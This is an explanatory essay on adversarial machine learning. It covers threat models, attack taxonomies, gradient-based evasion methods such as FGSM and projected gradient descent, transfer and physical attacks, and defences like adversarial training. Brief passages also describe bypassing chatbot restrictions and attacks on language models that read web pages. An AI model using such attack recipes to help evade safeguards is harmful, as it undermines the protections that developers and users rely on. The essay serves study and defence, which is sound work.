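# The Security of Machine Learning Models, and How It Differs from Limits of Data and Interpretability

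## A trained model and three limits on it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A programmer who wants a machine to recognise junk mail or tumours collects many examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure turns them into a program, called a model, that gives answers for new cases. Banks, hospitals and social networks rely on such models, and some people have reasons to make them fail or to extract what they contain. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people do this and how to stop them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the field's subject as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. Attacks on the computers that host a model belong to ordinary cybersecurity.

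Models have two other well-known weaknesses. They depend on the examples they learned from, which may be few or misleading, and people often cannot tell how a model reaches its answers. Attackers might be exploiting one of these weaknesses, in which case security would need no separate fix. To judge whether that is so, it helps to know how a model is made.

### How a model is made

An email filter shows the process on a small scale. In *SPAM E-mail Database*, Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999) documented 4,601 messages they had gathered at Hewlett-Packard Labs, 1,813 of them spam. They reduced each message to 57 numbers: the frequencies of 48 words and six punctuation marks or symbols, and three measures of its use of capital letters. One more entry, the label, records whether the message was spam.

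A simple filter gives each of the 57 numbers a weight, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₇x₅₇

If the score is above zero, the message goes to the junk folder. Suppose the weight on "free" is 2, the weight on "george" is −3 and the constant b is −0.5. If "free" makes up 1 per cent of a message's words and nothing else affects the score, the message scores 1.5 and goes to the junk folder. If "george" makes up another 1 per cent, the score drops to −1.5 and the message goes to the inbox. The filter keeps only the weights and the constant from its examples.

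Nobody chooses them by hand. Training does it with the help of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford give the error on n training examples as an average,

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is the true label of example i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer and L is the penalty for the difference. The crudest penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training procedures mostly prefer a smoother penalty, which grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, because a slight change in a weight then produces a slight change in the loss. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson in the company's online course, sets out the loop. The weights start at random values near zero. The procedure calculates the loss, works out which way to move the weights to reduce it, moves them a small amount that way and starts again, until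 the loss stops falling.

The developers then test the model and deploy it, which means using it on mail that nobody has labelled. The split between training and deployment matters for security because someone who can tamper with the training examples has different options from someone who can only send the finished filter an email. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly on that basis.

Most of the models that people now find impressive are neural networks. They chain layers of weighted sums like the filter's, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and may have millions or billions of weights. Their training loop is essentially the same as the filter's.

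A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a neural network that first learns by predicting the next word or fragment of a word in text, much of it from the internet. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, for instance with examples of good replies. This second round, called post-training, accounts for a growing share of recent improvement, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment. In use, the model takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time, whereas the filter could only choose between two labels. Companies also connect language models to their own documents and let some of them browse the web or run commands on a computer, so a bad output can lead to a harmful action.

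### What a test score measures

A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Google's *Overfitting*, from the same course, gives the example of a model that separates healthy trees from sick ones in a forest. Its intricate, winding boundary puts all but two of the trees on the correct side, but gets many wrong in a new batch. The model has overfitted, which means it matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A model that predicts well on new examples generalises.

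To tell the two apart, developers hold back some of their examples from training as a test set. The test error is the same average, taken over the test set. It is usually higher than the training error because a model always fits some coincidences in its training data along with the real pattern.

A test set stands in for the inputs a model will receive in use. Google lists three conditions for it to do this well: the examples must not influence one another, their source must not change much over time, and the training examples, test examples and real inputs must be statistically alike. Shuffling a collection before splitting it can make the training and test examples alike, but it cannot make them resemble next year's mail.

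Even when the conditions hold, the score is an average. Hopkins and colleagues report that filters built on their collection typically misclassify about 7 per cent of messages, or about 320 of the 4,601. The figure could be the same for a filter that makes scattered errors and one that bins every message from a particular bank. It also combines two kinds of mistake, although users mind losing good mail far more than seeing a little junk. When the researchers required that every good message in their collection be kept, between 20 and 25 per cent of the spam got through.

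So a good test score means that the model is usually right on inputs like the ones it trained on. It does not guarantee that the model will be right on any particular input, least of all one designed to make it fail.

### Three limits

**Data limitation** is a shortfall in the amount, coverage or quality of the examples a model learns from. With too few examples, chance patterns look like real ones. Coverage is the range of cases the examples include, and even a very large dataset can lack it. Google gives the example of a streaming service that wants to predict which new shows will be popular over the next three years. The service has hundreds of millions of examples from the past ten years, but it will still have trouble because viewers' tastes change. Such a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, when no attacker has caused it, is called a distribution shift.

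Data quality is harder to assess, because a model can learn the wrong thing from accurate records. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Patients with asthma did fare better in the records, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. The records showed how patients fared after treatment, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it.

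The spam collection shows how limited data can cause a problem on its own. Its good messages came from filed work and personal mail at Hewlett-Packard. One of the four researchers was George Forman, whose telephone number began with 650, so the word "george" and the number 650 became signs of honest mail. These clues help a personal filter but are useless in one for the general public. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), where the collection is published, advises anyone building a general filter to hide such clues or gather a much wider range of good mail. No one attacked this filter, and the simple version above is not hard to understand, since a reader who finds a large negative weight on "george" can guess what happened.

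**Lack of interpretability** means that people cannot understand how a model reaches its outputs. This definition is loose because the term has no settled meaning. Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable" in several senses, often without defining it, and argued that any claim about interpretability should specify which sense it uses. The 2018 paper *Explaining Explanations in AI* usefully separates transparency, which concerns how a model works internally, from interpretation after the fact, which concerns how it behaved and why.

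The strictest kind of transparency requires that a person could take an input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this, tediously, for a filter with 57 weights, but not for a network with a billion, or even for a simple weighted sum with enough terms. A weaker kind requires only that a person could read each part separately, but this can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether its inputs also include old age or a weak immune system, so someone who read that weight alone could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

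When a model is too complex to read, developers often add an explanation afterwards. For an image, this may be a map of the pixels that would most change the output if altered. For a decision about a patient, it may be a list of similar past patients. Such explanations don't reduce accuracy, since the model is unchanged, but they can mislead. A map of important pixels applies only to one image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may yield a very different map. An explanation in words may be plausible without describing how the model got its answer, as is also true of the explanations people give for their own decisions. More ambitiously, some researchers try to establish what the network's internal parts compute. If they succeeded completely, they would make even models that no one could read weight by weight transparent.

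A neural network that grades peaches at a packing plant could be limited only by its lack of interpretability. Suppose it was trained on many carefully labeled photographs of every variety the plant handles, taken on the same conveyor belt and under the same lamps it works with now. It runs on a machine with no outside connection, nobody gains by fooling it, and it grades well for years. But if a manager asks why it rejected a particular peach, the engineers can offer little beyond the several million multiplications that produced the decision.

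**Insecurity** is a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability under attack. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, applies these three standard goals of computer security to an image-sharing site that uses a model to remove violent pictures.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access sensitive information. For the image site, this includes private posts, the pictures used in training and the workings of the model itself, since people who know the model's exact threshold can post pictures that fall just short of it. Integrity traditionally means that only authorised people can create or change information. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition better suited to models, in which an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to perform badly at its intended job and to give the outputs the attacker wants. This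 definition covers a spammer who gets a message past a filter without changing anything on the filter's computer. Availability means that users can get timely and reliable service. An attacker could flood the site with uploads so that violent pictures stay up longer, or could corrupt the model until its classifications are useless.

The words "under attack" exclude failures that involve no attacker. A filter that misjudges an unusual but innocent message is inaccurate, and Vassilev and colleagues place such failures outside the literature on attacks. A leak can also happen without an attacker. *Security & Privacy*, a chapter in a Harvard textbook, describes a language model that has memorised fragments of patients' conversations and repeats them to a member of the public. The chapter classes this as a privacy failure. It becomes a security failure when someone sets out to extract the fragments.

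Credit scoring shows that a model can be insecure even when people can read it. FICO, the US company behind a widely used score, trains its models by logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the spam filter's, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Lipton points out that borrowers can still manipulate the result. Someone who asks for a higher credit limit and spends no more than before improves the ratio of debt to available credit, and with it the score, without becoming any more able to repay. The records behind the score can be plentiful and correct, and readability doesn't prevent the manipulation. If anything, it helps the borrower, and FICO itself has suggested ways to raise a score. One could reply that the data are deficient because they contain too few borrowers who manipulate their scores, which is a small version of the case for treating security as a data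 problem.

### Whether security is a separate problem

The spam filter, the peach grader and the credit score show that the three terms mean different things. The limits could still have a common cause, just as one infection can produce both a cough and a fever.

A reasonable argument traces insecurity back to data. A model learns only an approximation of the intended line between, for example, violent and harmless pictures, and an attacker searches for places where the approximation differs from that line. *Security and Privacy* explains attacks on a model's inputs this way and lists better training data among the defences, though it doubts that any model will ever be perfect. On this view, attackers only find errors the model already has, and enough good examples would leave few to find.

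The argument from interpretability is that attackers succeed because they discover a weakness the model's developers did not know about. If the developers could see how the model works, they could find the weakness first and repair it.

The question is whether a model trained on ample, well-chosen and accurate examples, and whose workings people fully understood, could still fail under attack. If so, security needs its own tests and defences, however good the data and interpretability work is. Otherwise, effort now spent on security might do more good in data collection and interpretability research. The answer may also depend on the attack, since stealing a model's weights has little in common with giving it a doctored photograph.

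## What makes a failure a security failure

A test score measures how often a model is wrong when nobody is choosing its inputs to make it fail. Researchers who study attacks measure how often it is wrong when an opponent chooses the inputs. A model can do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

### Standard error and robust error

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and let y be the right answer. The standard error is the chance that the model gets an ordinary input wrong:

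P[f(x) ≠ y]

A test set estimates this number. The robust error is the chance that an attacker who starts from an ordinary input could turn it into one that the model gets wrong:

P[there is an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y]

Here B(x) is the set of versions of x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. For an email filter, it might contain every rewording of an advertisement that still sells the product. The right answer must be the same for every version in the set, as it is in this example, since a reworded advertisement is still spam. If the attacker can change nothing, B(x) contains only x and the two errors are equal. Otherwise the robust error is at least as high as the standard error, and it may be far higher.

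Suppose a filter lets through one spam message in 10,000, always because the message contains a certain misspelling. Its standard error on spam, the share of spam messages it misclassifies, is 0.01 per cent, and a test on 1,000 of them would probably show no mistakes. But a spammer who can add the misspelling to any message can get every message through, so the filter's robust error, the share of spam messages that can get through when spammers are able to alter them, is 100 per cent.

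*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a model can make no mistakes on a large random test and still make mistakes that a deliberate search finds. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, which marks a point in a 500-dimensional space. Every point lay on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model had to tell which. The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million more. They then started from random points and searched along the same sphere, so that the right answer could not change, and found mistakes. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

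The explanation lies in the geometry. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. The arrangement that keeps a model's mistakes farthest from everything else is a single cap around one pole. Even so, a cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to nearly every point. The researchers proved that the average distance to the nearest mistake can be no more than about

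Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the share of the sphere that the model gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 1 per cent of mistakes and 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or about a tenth of the sphere's radius. No choice of network can get round it. The proof applies only to spheres, however, and nobody had shown at the time that so tight a limit held for photographs.

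Robust error is also harder to measure than standard error. Researchers usually run an attack and count its successes, but the attack can miss inputs that would cause errors, so the true robust error may be higher than the reported one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

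Which error matters more depends on how often attackers turn up. If they send a share a of all inputs, and always find a mistake when one is within reach, the model's overall error is

(1 − a) × standard error + a × robust error.

Defences often raise a model's error on ordinary inputs to lower its error under attack. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended image model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

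Robust error covers only attacks that change the input to a trained model. It does not cover someone working out that a patient's record was in the training data, because this causes no wrong answer, or someone corrupting the training data, because this changes f. Security researchers describe the attacker more fully to cover these cases.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, since an attacker with enough money and access can defeat almost any system.

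An attacker may want the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as labeling a cat as a dog, or any wrong answer. The attacker may also want to make the model useless to others or to learn something secret.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, and can therefore calculate the gradient, which shows which small changes to an input would increase the loss fastest. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker also knows the training data and the model's design, and they call intermediate levels of knowledge gray-box. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box tests as a way to see how well a system withstands the strongest possible attacker.

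Researchers use terms like "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found one paper that used "white-box" for an attacker who knew everything except the training data, and another that called almost the same attacker "gray-box". A third paper described its attacker, in a single sentence, as having no access to the model and being able to query it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box labels and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each part of the system.

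For an attack on inputs, the attacker's capability determines B(x). In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the strictest version allows only changes that nobody could notice, and the loosest allows any input. Most real cases fall in between. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers won't mind a cropped picture. A spammer can write a message from scratch, as long as it still advertises the product. Attackers may also be able to alter training examples, their labels, the weights or the source code.

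Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, produced an early map of the possibilities. Their example was an intrusion detector, a program that learns to sort network traffic into normal activity and break-ins. They classified attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters what the detector learns, by way of its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the detector for weaknesses.
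- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one break-in or a small set of them. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any break-in that gets past. The researchers treat this axis as a continuous scale.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets break-ins accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the detector becomes unusable, and its owners may switch it off.

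An attacker makes a causative, targeted attack on integrity by feeding the detector misleading traffic for weeks so that it will one day accept a particular break-in.

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps the outline but changes much of the detail. It replaces the influence axis with a division between attacks during training and attacks after deployment, though some attacks need both stages. To use a backdoor, for example, an attacker typically plants corrupted examples during training and later presents an input containing the trigger. The taxonomy also adds privacy as a separate type of violation, alongside integrity and availability. Barreno and colleagues had noted that a model might reveal confidential training data, but their table had no category for it. The newer taxonomy gives the attacker's knowledge and capabilities separate headings and keeps specificity mainly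 in the names of particular attacks.

The newer taxonomy also treats predictive and generative AI separately. Predictive models, such as the spam filter, choose a label or estimate a number. Generative models produce text, images or other content, and are open to a fourth kind of violation, misuse, in which someone deliberately bypasses the developer's limits on a model's outputs. The attacker may be an ordinary customer, and the forbidden answer may be accurate. Robust error is hard to apply to these cases because a request to a chatbot rarely has a single right answer y. Attackers also gain a new capability, because many generative systems read web pages and documents that outsiders can edit.

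### Hard cases

A self-driving car misses one stop sign because snow has covered it and another because someone has put a specially designed sticker on it. Only the second is a security failure, because an attacker caused it. If a prankster had packed the snow onto the first sign to fool passing cars, that would have been an attack too, even if the camera's picture were identical. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition of adversarial examples that depends on an attacker having supplied the input, whatever it looks like.

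The car must stop whoever or whatever covered the sign. It also has to cope with junctions where the sign is missing, since signs do blow over, as the same researchers point out. The cause matters more when engineers estimate the risk. Past winters give a fair idea of how often snow will hide a sign, and snow is not aimed at the most dangerous junction, whereas a person with stickers can pick that junction and repeat whatever works.

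A vulnerability is a property of the model, so a language model can have one before anyone attacks it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot an innocent question, and the odd phrasing happens to bypass its restrictions and produce dangerous instructions. This is an accident, because the user didn't mean to bypass anything. If the user posts the phrasing online and others copy it to get the instructions, they are attacking the model. The same weakness allows both the accident and the attack, so a developer who learns of the accident has already found a security vulnerability.

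A spammer may not know that a model is filtering their messages. Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine learning system invisible if its operation is not apparent to the people it acts on, who may get no clear feedback or get it only after a long delay. A spammer who rewords messages because sales are poor is still attacking the filter, since they are pursuing the result it exists to prevent and adjusting until they succeed. The case is more marginal when a spammer changes nothing and hopes for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The sender is hostile, but their chance of success is just the filter's usual error rate on that kind of mail.

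Ordinary unreliability and distribution shift are not security failures, because nobody is trying to cause the mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector and found that most were merely unlike its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

Attackers change the inputs too, so an attack can resemble a shift. The order in which the attacker and defender move helps to distinguish the two. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attacker who settles on a method without considering the defender's model produces a fixed range of inputs. The defender can collect samples and train on them, much as a carmaker can collect photographs of snowy signs. Unlike snow, an attacker who moves second can study the new model and adapt to it. Spam involves both, because many senders keep using old tricks while others watch what gets through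 and adjust.

### Three questions about any failure

Three counterfactual questions make it possible to compare failures with different causes:

1. Would the failure remain if nobody were trying to cause it?
2. Would it remain if the model had unlimited clean data?
3. Would it remain if people fully understood the model?

A failure is a security failure if the answer to the first question is no. The other two questions are relevant to whether security is really a problem of data or of interpretability. A single failure can depend on several things.

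In the second question, "clean data" means correctly labelled examples of the inputs a model receives in ordinary use, with no tampering by an attacker. If it also included every possible attack with the right answer attached, any model that learned it all would be secure by definition, and the question would be trivial. In the third question, "understood" has to include the chance to act on the knowledge, since understanding a fault doesn't repair it.

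For the Hewlett-Packard filter's reliance on the word "george" as a sign of legitimate email, the answer to the first question is yes and the answers to the other two are no. Two of these answers are reversed for the manipulated credit score, because that failure requires someone trying to cause it and persists even though people can read the model.

The answer to the second question can vary from one model to another. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on their spheres and could check its accuracy by looking at 500 coefficients. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but 325 of the coefficients were wrong and an attacker could find errors. When they trained it on the larger number of points they had used for the first network, every coefficient was right and no errors remained. The first network still had errors after training on that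 many points.

### How realistic are the attackers?

Much of the research on robust error has assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack with undetectable changes of this kind, and found no convincing example. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign, for instance, can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

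They also showed that a defence against small changes may be worth little against an attacker who isn't limited to them. The best defence then known for images of handwritten digits limited the damage from slight changes to the pixels. When the researchers altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit legible, the defended model failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

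Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. His colleagues held that a defence which increases ordinary mistakes should be presumed to make a system less secure, because it leaves an attacker more mistakes to find. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes often doesn't matter, because an attacker cares whether a mistake is easy to find, whether it can be repeated and whether other models share it. The misspelling in the spam example supports his view, because it is rare but still very damaging. It doesn't justify the assumption that attackers make only tiny changes.

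Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, looked for evidence of what attackers do. In July 2022, a commercial phishing detector had flagged 9,174 web pages as uncertain. The researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The phishers had used simple methods. They had blurred or cropped logos, restyled company names or left them out, and stretched images. Some of these methods had been in use for decades, and none seemed to need a gradient.

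The same researchers explain why a gradient may be of little use against a large company. To post spam on Facebook, an attacker must get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and suspicious patterns of activity before a model judges the content itself. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which check was responsible. The amount of computing an attack uses is also a poor measure of the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning pair needed only 320 queries but took 42 days, while a lone competitor used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

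Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may have used gradients, since a page made by calculation may look just like one made by guesswork. Their sample also included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a later paper that Apruzzese also co-wrote, by contrast cites the same pages as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, and describes more than 9,000 sites as having evaded the detector. That overstates the finding, because the detector had marked those pages as uncertain and most of the ones reviewed showed no sign of deliberate evasion. Still, the 100 pages do show people trying to defeat a model, sometimes successfully, whether or not they used calculus to do it.

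*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers another reply, that an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one follows much the same strategy as one who computes gradients, only less efficiently. The paper assumes this similarity and doesn't test it. A stronger reply is that, as Vassilev and colleagues note, attackers can compute an attack on a language model whose weights anyone can download and then use it against a closed one, because some attacks work on both. An attacker may therefore need no white-box access to the model they want to break. For network intrusion detectors, however, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

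The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a broader objection in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, published on Schneier on Security. Researchers have built a toy turtle that a model classifies as a gun, but an intruder who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun". Copying a model from a badly protected server is also usually easier than reconstructing it through thousands of queries. Schneier compares this with cryptography, where attackers mostly bypass the mathematics and exploit the software. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues similarly from within the field that designers should consider the security of the whole system, because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind defences that protect only the model.

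Schneier does not conclude that attacks on models are unimportant. An attacker can send a crafted input through the system's normal interface, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer and may be easier to repeat on a large scale. Fixing the server would not prevent these attacks.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the threat models behind the six most studied attacks all apply to systems in use, but that researchers often credit attackers with information they would seldom have. Together with the phishing pages, this suggests that real attackers tend to know less about the model than the usual laboratory attacker but have far more freedom to change the input. A defence tested only against tiny, well-informed changes could therefore use more resources than necessary to guard against attackers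 who know the model well, while being too weak against larger changes to the input.

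## Inputs crafted to cause errors

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to a finished model to make the model err. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The phishers who blurred and cropped company logos made theirs by hand, but most research concerns changes that a computer calculates, usually to photographs and usually too small for a person to notice. Even a weighted sum like the spam filter's shows why such small changes can matter.

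### Many small changes

A model might multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results to get a score. The inputs could be the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, in a 100-by-100-pixel picture. An attacker wants to raise the score but may change each input by at most 0.01.

A change to one input alters the score by the size of the change times that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. The attacker should therefore raise every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add

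0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10.

Now suppose the changes are just as large but go up or down at random, like the speckle in a photograph taken in poor light. Each one adds or subtracts 0.001 with equal probability, so most of them cancel out. The standard deviation gives the typical size of what remains. Each change has a variance of 0.001², or 0.000001. The variances of independent changes add up, so the total has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of

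√0.01 = 0.1.

The attack moves the score a hundred times as far as the noise does, although both change every pixel by the same amount. With n inputs, weights of size m and changes of size ε, the attack moves the score by εmn and random noise moves it by about εm√n, a ratio of √n. The ratio is somewhat smaller if the weights differ in size. It would be at most about 7.5 for the spam filter's 57 inputs, and up to 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers.

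Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits. When the researchers changed every pixel by a quarter of its range, raising or lowering it according to its weight in the model, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

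Anyone who can see this model's weights can work out exactly why the attack succeeds, and the attacker uses the same knowledge to carry it out.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, because its layers combine the pixels in many ways. The attacker can instead use the gradient, which gives, for each pixel in a given image, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights and lower it.

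Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(y, f(x)))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its numbers is positive or negative. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is exactly the best attack derived above. For a neural network it is an approximation, but in 2014 it made a network that read handwritten digits misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

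The researchers took this success as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that it fails, because there are typically many regions between an image and its altered version, and the network follows different linear rules in each. The one-step method works anyway, and researchers still disagree about why networks have adversarial examples.

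Because the gradient changes as the image changes, a single large step can go astray. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical version. Digital images store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. The attack runs as follows:

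1. Add a random change within the limit to the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient at the image as it now stands.
3. Move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2.

A limit on how much an image x may be changed defines B(x), the set of allowed versions of that image. An iterative procedure searches this set for the version that the model handles worst. Bartoldson and colleagues run ten rounds of this search when they train a model and 40 when they test one. A failed search does not prove that the model is safe.

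### Attacks that carry over

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can train a substitute for the same task, create images that fool the substitute, and send them to the real target. These images often fool the target too, which researchers call transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples that fool networks of different designs and networks trained on different parts of a dataset.

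The linear model makes this less surprising. Suppose a second model also has 10,000 weights of ±0.1, but their signs match the first model's for only 60 per cent of the inputs. A change calculated against the first model then raises the second model's score by 0.001 for each of 6,000 inputs and lowers it by the same amount for each of the other 4,000. The net rise is 2, compared with 10 for a direct attack, but this is still twenty times the effect of random noise. Models that learn the same task from similar examples are likely to match at least that closely.

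Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, images made to fool one digit-reading network fooled a second one 40.9 per cent of the time, less than half the rate of a direct attack. That rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Attacks on physical objects have a different difficulty. A sticker on a road sign must work from many distances and angles and in changing light, and the attacker does not control the individual pixels in the camera's picture. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values will usually fail. So the attacker simulates many views of the object, with random rotations, sizes and lighting, and searches for the pattern that raises the average loss across all of them:

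maximise over δ: the average over views t of L(y, f(t(x + δ)))

Here δ is the change to the object's surface and t(x + δ) is a picture of the altered object from one view. This method produced the pattern on the toy turtle that a model classified as a gun. These attackers rarely try to make the change invisible. They restrict it to a patch or surface they can print and use whatever colours they like, which is closer to the freedom that real spammers and phishers have.

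### Training on attacked inputs

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(y, f(x + δ)) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the change to each example that increases the loss most, and developers approximate this change with projected gradient descent. The outer part is the ordinary training loop, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. As the weights change, the old attacks are no longer the most damaging, so developers must calculate new ones in every round.

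For a linear model, the inner part needs no search, because an attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or 10 in the example above. Adversarial training then requires the score to be on the right side of the line by more than that amount. A weight that helps only slightly on ordinary examples may no longer be worth keeping, because it also increases how far an attacker can lower the score.

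Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this training in which half of the loss came from ordinary digits and half from digits altered by their one-step method. The network's error under that attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, and the error was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. This is expected from the √n calculation, since random changes almost never point in a damaging direction, so a network learns little about attacks from them.

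Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each round of training by nine. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation enough to train a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images. They did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then trained briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

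Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, though some of the benefit spreads. Wang and colleagues trained only against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, yet their model also did better than earlier ones of its type against attacks with a limit on the total change. Adversarial training also helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, but this security measure can make a model much worse at coping with a particular distribution shift, such as fog. In *RobustBench*, a guide to their public benchmark of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give results for 1,000 small photographs with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent correctly.

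### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed many other defences, but a large share worked only because they disabled the attack used to test them. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, but the network itself is as fragile as before, and a change that pushes enough pixels over a rounding threshold will still fool it. Random changes to the input can also interfere with the gradient, as can a long internal calculation that is hard to trace backwards.

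In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences that had been accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. In one of their techniques, used against steps such as rounding, the attacker runs the real model to get its answer but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step were a smooth function, such as one that leaves the pixel unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but accurate enough to guide the attack. Against defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

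In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. Adaptive attacks became the standard test of defences because a real attacker can often study a defence before choosing how to attack it. Testing a defence only against attacks that existed before it is much less demanding.

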